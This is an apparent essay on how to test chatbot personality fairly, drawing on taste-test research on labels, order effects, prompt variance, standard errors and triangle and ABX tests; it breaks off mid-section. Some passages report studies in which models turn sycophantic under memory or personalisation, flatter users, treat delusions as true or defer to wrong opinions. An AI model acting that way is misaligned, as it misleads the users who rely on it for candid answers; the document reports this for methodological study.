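| von Felten and colleagues | An AI was assisting the mouse | Expected performance | Workload, usability, speed and accuracy |
| Morabito and colleagues | The model was stronger or weaker than it was | Expected intelligence and usefulness; style of prompting, mainly in one task | Quality of the work |
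| Klesel and Messer | The model had five stars or three | Satisfaction and perceived quality after use | Number and length of prompts |
| Liu and colleagues | The model was American or Chinese | Trust in its intentions before use | Trust in its competence, perceived objectivity, change of opinion |

Labels easily changed what people expected, but the evidence on ratings after use is mixed. None of the four experiments found that a label changed how well people performed or how far a chatbot persuaded them, so labels seem to have little influence on the work itself. If a user says "I get better work out of this model", someone can check that against the work, but there is no such check for a claim about experience, such as "I like working with this model more".

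*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that expectations can affect judgements of content. In two experiments with 1,260 participants in total, the researchers used short statements to raise or lower expectations before showing people suggestions of equal quality. People rated the suggestions more favourably when they expected more of them, the same assimilation effect as in the wine and poetry experiments. The distortion grew with the gap between expectation and actual quality.

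Sun, Wu and colleagues similarly found in *Label Effects* that people trust the same text more if they believe a human wrote it than if they believe an AI did. They also tracked readers' eyes and found that people relied heavily on the label when deciding whether to trust the text.

### Warmth, candour and brand names

Most of these ratings concern ability, not personality or candour. Morabito and colleagues used an intelligence questionnaire that covers whether a model seems competent, knowledgeable, responsible, intelligent and sensible, with an extra question on whether it seems natural or artificial. Someone could give a model full marks on the first five and still find it cold. Klesel and Messer defined quality as how accurate and reliable the information seems, which doesn't cover whether a model volunteers bad news.

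The work of Pataranutaporn and colleagues is more relevant, because warmth is close to the empathy they measured. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then asked how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video attributed more of these capacities to the models than the others did, and the researchers found the same in a second experiment nine months later. But participants were rating language models in general, not the manner of one they had just used, so the result shows only that a description can change which human-like qualities people are willing to attribute to a chatbot.

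The Chinese label lowered trust in the model's intentions but not in its competence, much as brand names changed only some judgements of beer. If chatbot brand names work the same way, a company known for honest models would get higher ratings for candour but not necessarily for intelligence. Results on perceived intelligence would then be a poor guide to how much the same names affect impressions of honesty or warmth.

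To measure how a model's name affects ratings, researchers could show people identical replies under the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ask how warm and how candid each reply is. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students instead compared the three chatbots' own answers with the true names in view, and chose which pair to compare, often based on familiarity or preference. The researchers wanted to capture how students really choose their tools, but because the names were visible, a preference for Claude could come from the answer, the name or both.

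Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, swapped the three names, but their raters were language models. Few experiments, if any, swap real brand names and ask people about personality or candour. It is therefore unknown how much of the warmth that users report in one company's chatbot is due to the name.

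## How the order of comparison changes the verdict

Hiding the models' names removes the label effect, but a judge still has to read one answer before the other. Market researchers have worked on the same problem since the 1950s, because people comparing two products by taste also have to try one first.

Position bias is a tendency to favour whatever comes in a certain place, such as first or on the right. Carry-over is the influence of one item on the judgement of the next. It can produce contrast, so that an ordinary reply seems cold after a gushing one. Fatigue makes judges less discerning or less patient as a session goes on.

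### Position bias

Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice*, told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste several local wines and choose a favourite at the end. Each person actually got two to five glasses of the same wine. Of the 32 people who had two glasses, 22 preferred the first. The first glass also did well in longer series, but people who knew a lot about wine often chose the last glass in series of four or five.

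Mantonakis and colleagues explain this with a running contest, in which tasters compare each new wine with their favourite so far. Suppose the favourite wins 70% of the time. In a series of five, the first wine must win four times in a row, so its chance is 24% (0.7⁴). The second must beat the first and then win three more times, so its chance is about 10%. The last has to win only once, so its chance is 30%. To fit their results closely, they also had to assume that later favourites are harder to beat and that novices compare less diligently.

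A much larger test suggests that order matters more when people can't see the brand. Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed data on 8,000 American shoppers who each chewed two gums and said which they liked better. Each gum came first equally often. When the gums had no wrappers, 63.4% of people preferred the first one, compared with 58.2% when the wrappers showed the brands. Hunt had predicted this on the theory that people rely on order when they have little other information. If that also holds for chatbots, order needs more careful control when the models' names are hidden.

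The size of the bias also depended on the question. Only about 54% said that the first gum was softer or sweeter, but 62.4% of those who chewed unwrapped gum said the first one cooled their mouth more. Asking about a specific quality instead of a preference therefore does not reliably prevent the bias.

Coming first is not always an advantage. According to Hunt, a 1972 review of 463 product tests by Penny and colleagues found that the first product had the edge in 31% of them, the second in 36% and neither in 33%. *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019) found no clear position bias when 288 people compared grapefruit juices. But *The First Position Effect* (Brömlage, Strack and Volkmer, 2014) combined 80 tests in which people rated a series of products, and found that the first got higher ratings on average (*d* = 0.25). If these differences follow a bell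 curve, about 60% of people would rate the first product above their own average for the rest. Experienced participants showed the bias as much as newcomers.

Some of the disagreement may come from how similar the products were. In 1956 Mitchell tested four pairs of whiskies, ranging from identical to very different. The more alike the two whiskies were, the more people favoured the first. Two versions of one chatbot may be more like Mitchell's similar pairs than his different ones. If so, order would matter most when users have the fewest differences to judge by.

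### Carry-over, contrast and fatigue

Mitchell suspected that the first whisky left a trace on the palate that made the second taste stronger and less pleasant. To test this, Mitchell gave half the tasters an extra sample beforehand. They showed no preference for the first whisky of the pair, while the other tasters preferred it. This fits Mitchell's explanation, since both whiskies now followed another drink. Hunt objects that the second whisky now followed two drinks and should still have been affected more, unless the trace stops building up after one. Whatever the mechanism, a dummy sample at the start is an easy precaution, and Brömlage and colleagues also recommend it.

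Contrast arises because people judge the two products against different things. Ipsos explains in *Understanding the Order Effects in Sequential Monadic Product Tests* (2017) that someone may compare the first product with whatever they last used at home, but the second with the first. However, the effect was small when Kim, Lee and colleagues tested it in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008). They gave people pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies, some identical and some different, and the order of the pairs only occasionally produced slight contrast effects.

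Fatigue shows up in longer sessions. Hunt describes a 1970 experiment by Kamen and colleagues in which people rated between 4 and 12 samples of food and gave lower ratings in the later part of the session. (The fixed order of tasks in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues leaves room for the same effect.)

The last item can still win if people choose a favourite at the end. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect at real tastings with long series of whiskies. Stronger whiskies tended to come later, but the last whisky's advantage remained after the researchers accounted for alcohol content and age.

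### Preferences between identical products

Mantonakis and colleagues asked people for one favourite, so nobody could answer that the wines tasted the same. Adding a "no preference" option only partly solves this. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave over 2,000 people pairs of identical products. With potato chips, only about 30% chose "no preference", wherever it appeared on the answer sheet. The share rose to as much as 60% when the sheet had two or three "no preference" options.

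Culture also affects how often people state a preference between identical products. Hasegawa and colleagues found that 24% of Americans but only 9% of Japanese participants given identical juices reported no preference.

A likely reason is that asking people which product they prefer suggests to them that the products differ. Kim and colleagues found slightly fewer false preferences when people rated each product on a scale and the researchers compared the ratings.

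A test of two chatbots should offer a "no preference" option, but even then a stated preference doesn't always mean that the models differ. The tester also needs to know how many people state a preference between identical samples. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses this share, called the "identicality norm". It varies between kinds of product, so the figure for potato chips can't be used for chatbots.

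Suppose that, given two answers from the same model, 35% of users prefer the one labelled X, 35% prefer Y and 30% have no preference. Now the tester compares two different models and gets one of these results:

- 35% for X, 35% for Y and 30% with no preference. This is what one would expect if users saw no difference.
- 50% for X, 20% for Y and 30% with no preference. Just as many people state a preference as before, but they now lean towards X.
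- 45% for X, 45% for Y and 10% with no preference. Neither model wins, but far fewer people are indifferent, which suggests that users can see a difference and disagree about which model they like.

Without the identical pair, the last result would look like a tie. The baseline has to be fairly precise, though. Christensen and colleagues showed that one proposed test gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

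*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using the identical pair to screen participants as well, by dropping everyone who states a preference between the identical samples. According to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, this often leaves only 20–35% of participants. The experiment in that paper kept 80–90% by using unusual instructions and questions that reversed the pressure to state a preference.

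### Balancing the order

The usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, which means giving each product each position equally often. Suppose that 200 people compare products A and B, half of them starting with A and half with B:

| Order | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 65% | 35% |
| B first | 45% | 55% |
| Average | 55% | 45% |

A tester who always showed A first would report a clear win for A, while one who always showed B first would report a win for B. The balanced estimate is 55% for A. The position effect is 10 points, which A gains by coming first and loses by coming second. If 150 of the 200 people had started with A, its share would have been 60%.

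The average does not show that 55% of people prefer A, because the same table would result if 45% always chose A, 35% always chose B and 20% chose whichever came first. Among people with a real preference, A would lead by 56% to 44%, a wider gap than the test's 55% to 45%. Balancing the order keeps order-driven choices from favouring either product, but they still shrink the measured difference. In an example from the market-research magazine Quirk's, order-driven choices and false preferences reduce a real lead of 20 points to 14, which makes it harder to detect.

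With more than two products, simple rotation is not enough. If the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, each product takes each position once, but B comes straight after A in three of the four orders. If A leaves a bitter taste, B suffers for it far more often than the others. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to avoid this. (This is the statistician E. J. Williams, not the Williams of the lemonade stand.) A Williams square for four products looks like this:

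| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each product still takes each position once, and now also comes directly after every other product exactly once. With 40 people, the tester would put 10 in each group. An even number of products needs as many orders as there are products, but an odd number needs twice as many, so three chatbots need six orders. MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989) brought these squares into consumer testing in *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation*, which gives ready-made tables for 4 to 16 samples.

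The square balances only the effect of the item immediately before. For instance, B and D each come two places after A once, but C never does. If A is so memorable that it still affects judgements two tastings later, it will not affect the other products equally. Williams gives separate, larger designs for effects that last this long.

Balancing the order also doesn't cancel carry-over that is stronger in one direction than the other. For example, people might like two gums, A and B, equally when they try them on different days, but A is so minty that it dulls the taste of B, while B has no effect on A. A might then get 65% of choices when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The balanced average is 57.5%, so A still has an advantage, but only because it dulls the taste of B. A longer break between the gums would help more than balancing the order more carefully.

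### Left panel, right panel

Chatbot tests often show answers side by side, so position on the screen matters as well as order in time. Studies of other displays give no general rule about which position people favour. According to *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, people favour the ends of a restaurant menu, the middle of a supermarket shelf and the top of a ballot.

In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four unnamed models at once, shown in a row of panels, and then rank them. Because the researchers assigned the positions at random, each panel should have held the favourite 25% of the time. From left to right, the shares were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%, and only the rightmost panel had a significant advantage. Its odds of holding the favourite were 1.19 times those of the leftmost panel.

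Differences between the models mattered more than panel position. The most popular model's odds of being chosen were about 1.7 times those of the unmodified base model. But the two most popular models were only 3.3 points apart when people chose between their opening replies. With a fixed layout, being in the rightmost panel could have determined which of those two seemed better.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analysed 27,734 comparisons and found that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, whereas three LLM judges all favoured it. The human split could be even overall despite individual biases, if some people favour the first answer and others the second.

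Position probably matters more when people are in a hurry. *Copilot Arena* (2025) shows programmers two code completions, one above the other, in random order. A busy programmer may accept the first one that looks usable. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) guards against this by keeping only cases where the programmer accepted the second completion, because programmers who did so were more likely to have looked at both.

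### The old version always comes first

Counterbalancing is rarely possible when a company updates its chatbot. Long-standing users all use the old version first, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of the update. If the old version opened every reply with praise, a merely polite new version may seem cold to these users but friendly to someone who starts with it.

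A fixed correction for bias towards the old version won't work, because fading memories also affect the comparison. In *When the best appears to be saved for last* (2009), Li and Epley argue that as memories fade, judgements of earlier options drift towards the average. A much-loved old model should then seem less special after a few months, and an irritating one less irritating. For a good model, this drift would weaken nostalgia, while a bias towards whichever version came first would strengthen it. A tester who still has access to both versions could check for order effects by having half of a group of newcomers start with the new one and the other half with the old one.

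The first chatbot a person uses might also set a standard for later ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025. Among the 139 who rated ChatGPT, the 100 who had started with it gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.16 out of 5. The 39 who had started with a competitor gave it 2.82, a gap of 1.34 points. The average ratings of ChatGPT and Claude differed by only 0.02.

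A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers made several exploratory comparisons without correcting for how many they made. But it is only a correlation, as Awan and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited a convenience sample, mostly through Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80% of those who gave their details used AI chatbots daily or almost daily. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and never rated it, which would raise the average rating from those who stayed.

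The people who started with another chatbot may also have been harder to please from the start. Only 12 of the 139 said they had switched to ChatGPT from another main chatbot, so at least 27 of the 39 had not. Some of them may have kept a competitor as their main chatbot and used ChatGPT only occasionally because they liked it less. That preference, rather than the order in which they tried the two, would then explain their low ratings.

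## How prompts, context and chance imitate a difference in personality

Even when a tester hides the models' names and balances the order, a single model can give two very different answers. A tester who doesn't know how much one model's answers vary may mistake this variation for a difference between models.

### Chance and wording

Chatbots usually show one answer at a time, so users rarely see what else the model might have written. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people ten answers that GPT-4 had given to the same question. One puzzle was to work out whether Keira, Clarissa or Olive has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so the answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers began by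 naming Keira, and some of those then contradicted themselves. A user who saw only one of the two clear answers would have thought the model was good at reasoning.

Chance affects some qualities more than others. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They used ten versions of the prompt, including one full of typing errors and one that told the model to be a highly creative person, and ran each version 100 times on each model. An automated system scored the ideas for originality. The variation in the results broke down as follows:

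| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Chance between runs | 11% | 34% |

Some prompts suit some models better than others. Chance also accounted for a third of the variation in the number of ideas, so a user who tries two models once each could easily conclude that one is more forthcoming when it only happened to produce more ideas.

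Rewording a question without adding information sometimes makes little difference. When Messing gave models multiple-choice questions in four wordings, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. But Messing also cites a test in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 percentage points. Such figures can include some chance variation, so *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

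Models' scores on personality questionnaires also depend on the prompt. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), scores hardly varied over five runs under neutral conditions, but they shifted when the prompt described a location or event. The conscientiousness score of AutoGen, a system in which several AI agents work together, fell by nearly 20 points with several of the locations. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that scores changed with the input but, unlike *PTCBENCH*, found high volatility even between repeated measurements.

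### What the user brings to the conversation

The way a user writes is part of the prompt. Someone who writes "I've finally decided to quit my job and open a café!" invites congratulations, while someone who asks about the risks of opening a café invites a list of risks. The first user may then describe the model as warm, and the second may describe it as sober.

Stating an opinion can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, cite experiments in which models agreed more often with beliefs users stated in the first person than with beliefs stated in the third person. Models also agreed more often when users gave their view first than when they objected after the first answer. A user who states opinions may therefore find a model more agreeable than a user who doesn't.

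The topic can affect tone more than the choice of model. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) had three OpenAI models generate 1,320 answers to health questions and used software to score how positive the answers sounded, from −1 to +1. GPT-4o scored about 0.4 points higher on average than GPT-5.2-thinking. But the health topic accounted for about 38% of the variation in scores, while the model and a small change in wording together accounted for about 12%. A user who asks one model about fitness and another about diabetes could easily mistake a difference between topics for a difference in warmth.

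The small change in wording was a remark that the user had seen a social media influencer do something. It did not significantly affect how positive the answers sounded, but it made GPT-4o's answers about 26 words shorter and GPT-5.2-thinking's about 51 words longer, widening the gap in length between them by nearly 80 words.

Memory can change which of two models seems more candid. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o made these judgements and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

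With no background information, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 41% of the time. The researchers then gave the models a short profile of each student, drawn from the conversations, and an instruction to personalise the answer. Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points, while GPT-5.1's did not change significantly. On these questions, a user could reasonably judge Gemini the more candid model with memory switched off and the less candid one with it switched on.

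The students' full conversations, without the profile or the instruction, raised Gemini's rate by only 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may matter more than what the model knows about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models given the old chats, and that extracting memories substantially increased it. *PersistBench* (2026) describes one way this can happen. If a stored note records that the user is an expert, the model may defer to the user's past opinions when answering a neutral question, even if those opinions are plainly wrong. A user who has forgotten the note would notice only that the model agrees with them.

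Longer conversations can also change a model's behaviour, even if the earlier messages are irrelevant. When Jain and colleagues put unrelated conversations before the request for advice, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini. The Llama figure excludes more than half of these conversations, because the model produced gibberish in them.

Two models can also do the same thing about equally often but at different points in a conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the ChatGPT app, both models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn. Someone who tries each model for five messages may therefore judge them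 differently from someone who continues for twenty.

### The app and the developer interface

Researchers usually test models through the API, because sending thousands of prompts with a script is easier than typing them into an app. Most users only use the app, which adds a system prompt and sometimes filters.

Kirgis and colleagues ran half of their conversations through the app and half through the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating the app's models. Research assistants scored each reply for negative behaviours such as flattery, harmful advice and treating delusions as true. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 instead behaved slightly worse in the app.

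Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from one model to the next. The improvement in the app was still large, since ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour there as ChatGPT-5. These ratios are rough, because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the research assistants' overall scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52). The results also date quickly, as the behaviour of the same API version completely reversed between tests two months apart.

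For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Gemini 100 statements on sensitive topics such as religion, politics, sex and violence, through both the website and the API, during one week of October 2025. They used GPT-4o to classify which answers were moderated, meaning that the chatbot filtered or held back content. By this measure, each chatbot moderated 18% of its answers on the website, while through the API ChatGPT moderated 13% and Gemini 9%.

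The researchers collected only one answer per statement from each interface, so the five-point difference for ChatGPT could be due to chance. GPT-4o's judgements also agreed only slightly with those of human annotators. However, a separate program trained to detect moderation found it in 82% of website answers and 58% of API answers. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size. A website user who finds a model evasive and a programmer who finds it forthcoming through the API may both be right.

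Instructing models to adopt a personality can almost erase the differences between them. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers told models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The choice of model explained only 0.3% of the variation in the models' self-reports and 2.6% of the variation in observers' ratings. These shares are small partly because the researchers made the personas very different. Still, if two companies gave their chatbots the same detailed character to play, users might struggle to tell the models apart by personality.

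Even within one app, a model name may cover more than one version. In autumn 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT without changing the model's name, and rolled the update out to eligible subscribers.

### What happens when vibe-testers write their own prompts

Vibe-testers choose what to ask as well as how to judge the answers. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, 82% of whom had vibe-tested a model, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well the answer fitted their work. 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. The respondents were hardly typical users, since only 6% were non-technical and 92% used AI every day.

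The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. The reviewers differed both in what they asked (the task, the background they gave, how strict the instructions were) and in what they valued (clarity, tone, whether the model felt human). The researchers looked for concrete, varied examples, so the collection can't show how common each of these habits is.

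Itzhak and colleagues then separated these two influences in an experiment. They took 100 short Python programming problems and invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 rewrote each problem as each user might phrase it. As a control, another program reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

Pairs of models then answered all the versions. One pair was GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model. If only one answer contained working code, it won. Otherwise, LLM judges chose the one that better suited the user in question. GPT-5.1 won the following shares of comparisons:

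| Invented user | Original problem | Control rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Every user had the same prompts for the original problems, but GPT-5.1's share ranged from 0.01 to 0.91 because the judges were looking for different things. In the beginner's row, the judges looked for the same things throughout, so the change in prompts raised GPT-5.1's share from 0.03 to 0.77.

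The researchers' explanation is that GPT-5.1 often gave short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length, like a tutor. A beginner who pasted in only the problem would probably have found GPT-5.1 curt, but one who mentioned being new to Python and asked for an explanation might have found it an excellent teacher.

Adding only one to three words for the beginner, such as asking for a "simple" function, also raised GPT-5.1's share, to 0.16. But the prompts did not always matter this much. In a comparison of two Qwen models of different sizes, the larger one's share for the beginner was 0.54 with both the original and the rewritten problems.

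The reversal for the beginner is also less secure than the jump to 0.77 suggests. When Qwen3-32B rewrote the problems instead, GPT-5.1's share rose only from 0.04 to 0.40, so it still lost most comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues suspect this was because GPT-5.1 was not among the judges that time. But in the main experiment, GPT-5.1 won 0.72 of comparisons even when the only judge was a model from outside the pair, so the way Qwen rewrote the problems probably mattered too.

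A bigger weakness is that language models stood in for users. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgements. They agreed with the LLM judges about 89% of the time on the original problems but only 50% of the time on the rewritten ones, where they agreed with one another only 40% of the time. The students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them, so the low agreement may be due more to the task than to the judges. But it is still unclear whether real beginners would have changed their minds as the judges did.

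All the tasks were programming problems with a single question and answer, and each model normally answered each prompt only once. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of prompts can change a verdict, but it can't show how often this happens when people ask for advice or comfort.

### True for one user, false in general

A beginner who always explains their situation may be right that GPT-5.1 teaches them better than GPT-OSS-20B. A colleague who enters only the problem and gets the opposite result has not refuted them. The beginner would be wrong only to conclude that GPT-5.1 is the better teacher for everyone.

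Researchers make a similar distinction when they test models' abilities. NIST, the American standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Its *New Report* says that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range.

The same distinction applies to warmth or candour. Suppose a tester gives two models the same *P* prompts, runs each prompt *R* times and averages the difference in warmth. If the prompts are a random sample of the ones the tester cares about, then:

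*variance of the average difference = prompt variance / P + sampling variance / (P × R)*

Prompt variance is how much the true gap between the models changes from one prompt to another. Sampling variance is how much the measured gap changes when the tester runs the same prompt again. Repeating a prompt *R* times divides the sampling variance by *R*, and averaging over *P* prompts divides both variances by *P*. Messing uses a longer formula of the same kind.

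The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the tester's estimate and the true average. If both variances equal 1, ten prompts with 20 repeats each give a variance of 1/10 + 1/200 = 0.105 and a standard error of about 0.32. A hundred prompts with two repeats each give 1/100 + 1/200 = 0.015 and a standard error of about 0.12. Both tests need 200 answers from each model, but the second is far more precise.

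| Prompts | Repeats | Answers per model | Standard error for prompts in general | Standard error for these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The last column leaves out prompt variance, because someone who cares only about these particular prompts has not sampled them from a larger set. Repeats are very useful to that person but much less useful to someone who wants to know about prompts in general, because they can't show how the models would handle a question the tester never asked. In Messing's test with multiple-choice questions, asking each one three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spreading the same number of calls more efficiently.

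It is reasonable to start by assuming that chance and the interaction between model and prompt contribute equal variance, at least for some qualities. When two models answer the same prompts, any effect a prompt has on both equally cancels out, so prompts affect the comparison only through this interaction. In the experiment by Haase and colleagues, the interaction explained 12% of the variation in originality and chance explained 11%. For the number of ideas, chance explained about three times as much as the interaction, so repeating each prompt would help more. But all ten prompts were versions of one question about a plastic bottle, and the gap between two models would probably vary more across unrelated questions.

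Suppose a user tries five favourite prompts once each on two models and finds one model a point warmer than the other. With both variances equal to 1, the standard error is 0.63, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 points. The models could easily be equally warm on average. Running each prompt 20 times would reduce the margin only to about 0.9 points.

Users' favourite prompts are not a random sample. A user may favour a prompt because their old model once answered it badly. If that answer was partly bad luck, a new model will tend to look better on the prompt even if it is no better overall. Rerunning the prompt on only the new model won't correct the comparison.

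Comparing two models on five favourite prompts therefore gives weak evidence about their general personalities, unless the difference is very large. It gives much better evidence about which model suits the user for those five tasks, particularly if the user runs each prompt a few times on both models. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to answer customers' complaints and tidy spreadsheets may not need to know anything else.

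## Whether people can tell two models apart when the names are hidden

Food companies use discrimination tests to find out, for example, whether customers will notice a cheaper ingredient. The same tests can show whether users notice a difference between two chatbots.

### Three tests and their arithmetic

In a triangle test, the taster gets three samples, two of one product and one of the other, and has to pick the odd one out. A person who tastes no difference will still be right a third of the time. The tester uses each of the six possible arrangements (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB) equally often, so that a habit of picking the middle glass doesn't help.

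Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that a share *D* of people can always tell the products apart and that everyone else guesses. The share of correct answers is then *D* + (1 − *D*)/3, which gives:

*D = (share correct − 1/3) / (2/3)*

If 50% of tasters pick the right glass, *D* is (0.50 − 0.33)/0.67, or 0.25, which means that only a quarter of them noticed the difference.

In an ABX test, a person gets a sample of each product, labelled A and B, and must say which of them a third sample, X, matches. Guessing gives 50% correct, so the share of people who could tell the products apart, corrected for guessing, is (share correct − 1/2)/(1/2). If 75% answer correctly, half of the people could tell.

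A paired test on a named attribute is simpler. Each person tries two products and says, for example, which is sweeter. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. A tester who has put more sugar in one drink knows the right answer, but nobody knows in advance which of two chatbots is warmer. The tester can instead count how often people choose the same model as the warmer one. A share well above or below 50% shows that they perceive a difference. However, if half of the participants find one model's jokes warm and the other half find them flippant, the result may be 50% even though everyone noticed the jokes.

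Testers often convert the result of a paired test into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). The idea is that a drink doesn't seem equally sweet at every sip. The impressions follow a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the two products' average impressions, in standard deviations. The difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so:

*d′ = √2 × z(share correct)*

Here *z* is the normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. If 76% of people choose the sweeter drink, *z* is 0.71 and d′ is 1.0. If 50% choose it, d′ is zero.

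The triangle test is harder than the paired test. Under the same assumptions, a difference of d′ = 1 produces 76% correct answers in the paired test but only about 42% in the triangle test, where tasters must compare three samples without knowing what to look for. The guessing correction would then suggest that 52% of people can tell the products apart in the paired test and 13% in the triangle test, so the corrected share depends on the test as well as on the tasters. People who fail a triangle test with two chatbots may still agree about which one is warmer when asked directly.

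### Three lagers in Portland

Robin Goldstein ran triangle tests at a beer bar in Portland, Oregon, in 2009, according to Blind Taste's *hide the label hide the difference* (2014), and later wrote them up with the economists Johan Almenberg and Anna Dreber. Brauwelt's *What's the difference between lagers?* (2014) reports that 138 people aged 21 to 70 took the tests, which used Heineken, Stella Artois and Budvar (known in the US as Czechvar).

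Overall, participants did no better than if they had been guessing. Econlife's *product differentiation and behavioral economics for beer and colas* reports that they did slightly better than chance in the first of three rounds and worse than chance in the other two. Econlife counts any share of correct answers above a third as a sign that people recognised a difference, but guessing alone would produce a share above a third in about half of all rounds.

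If 138 people guess, about 46 of them will be right. A tester would need about 56 correct answers to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. If one drinker in ten could always taste the difference and the rest guessed, about 55 answers would be correct, so a single round of this size would fail to detect that group roughly half the time. The results are good evidence that most drinkers could not tell these lagers apart, but weaker evidence that nobody could.

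Almenberg, Dreber and Goldstein concluded that loyalty to a brand of lager probably doesn't come from its taste. Young drinkers in *Probably not the best lager in the world* also failed to identify their favourite lager in a blind tasting. Their task was harder in one respect, because they had to rely on their memory of the taste instead of a labelled sample.

### Why chat differs from beer

These tests need to be adapted for chatbots, because two answers from one model usually differ. If a tester shows people the same ChatGPT answer twice, along with one answer from Claude, everyone will spot the odd one out. They would do just as well if the third text were another ChatGPT answer, so the test would not show whether they can tell the two models apart.

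A useful test must measure whether people can recognise a model on prompts they have not seen, despite the ordinary variation among its answers. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured this variation in five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale of shared words from 0 to 1, two answers from one chatbot to the same prompt scored 0.66 on average, and answers from two different chatbots scored 0.50. Each chatbot's answers therefore had something in common but still differed a good deal.

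Speech researchers have a similar problem, since nobody pronounces a word exactly the same way twice. They solve this by using different recordings of the same word. In the ABX task in *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* (2021), for example, A and X might be two recordings of "right" and B a recording of "light". When people take such a test, as in *Perceptimatic* (2020), they hear A, B and then X, and say whether X is more like A or B.

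### An ABX test with reference conversations

The same method works for chatbots if A and B are collections of answers:

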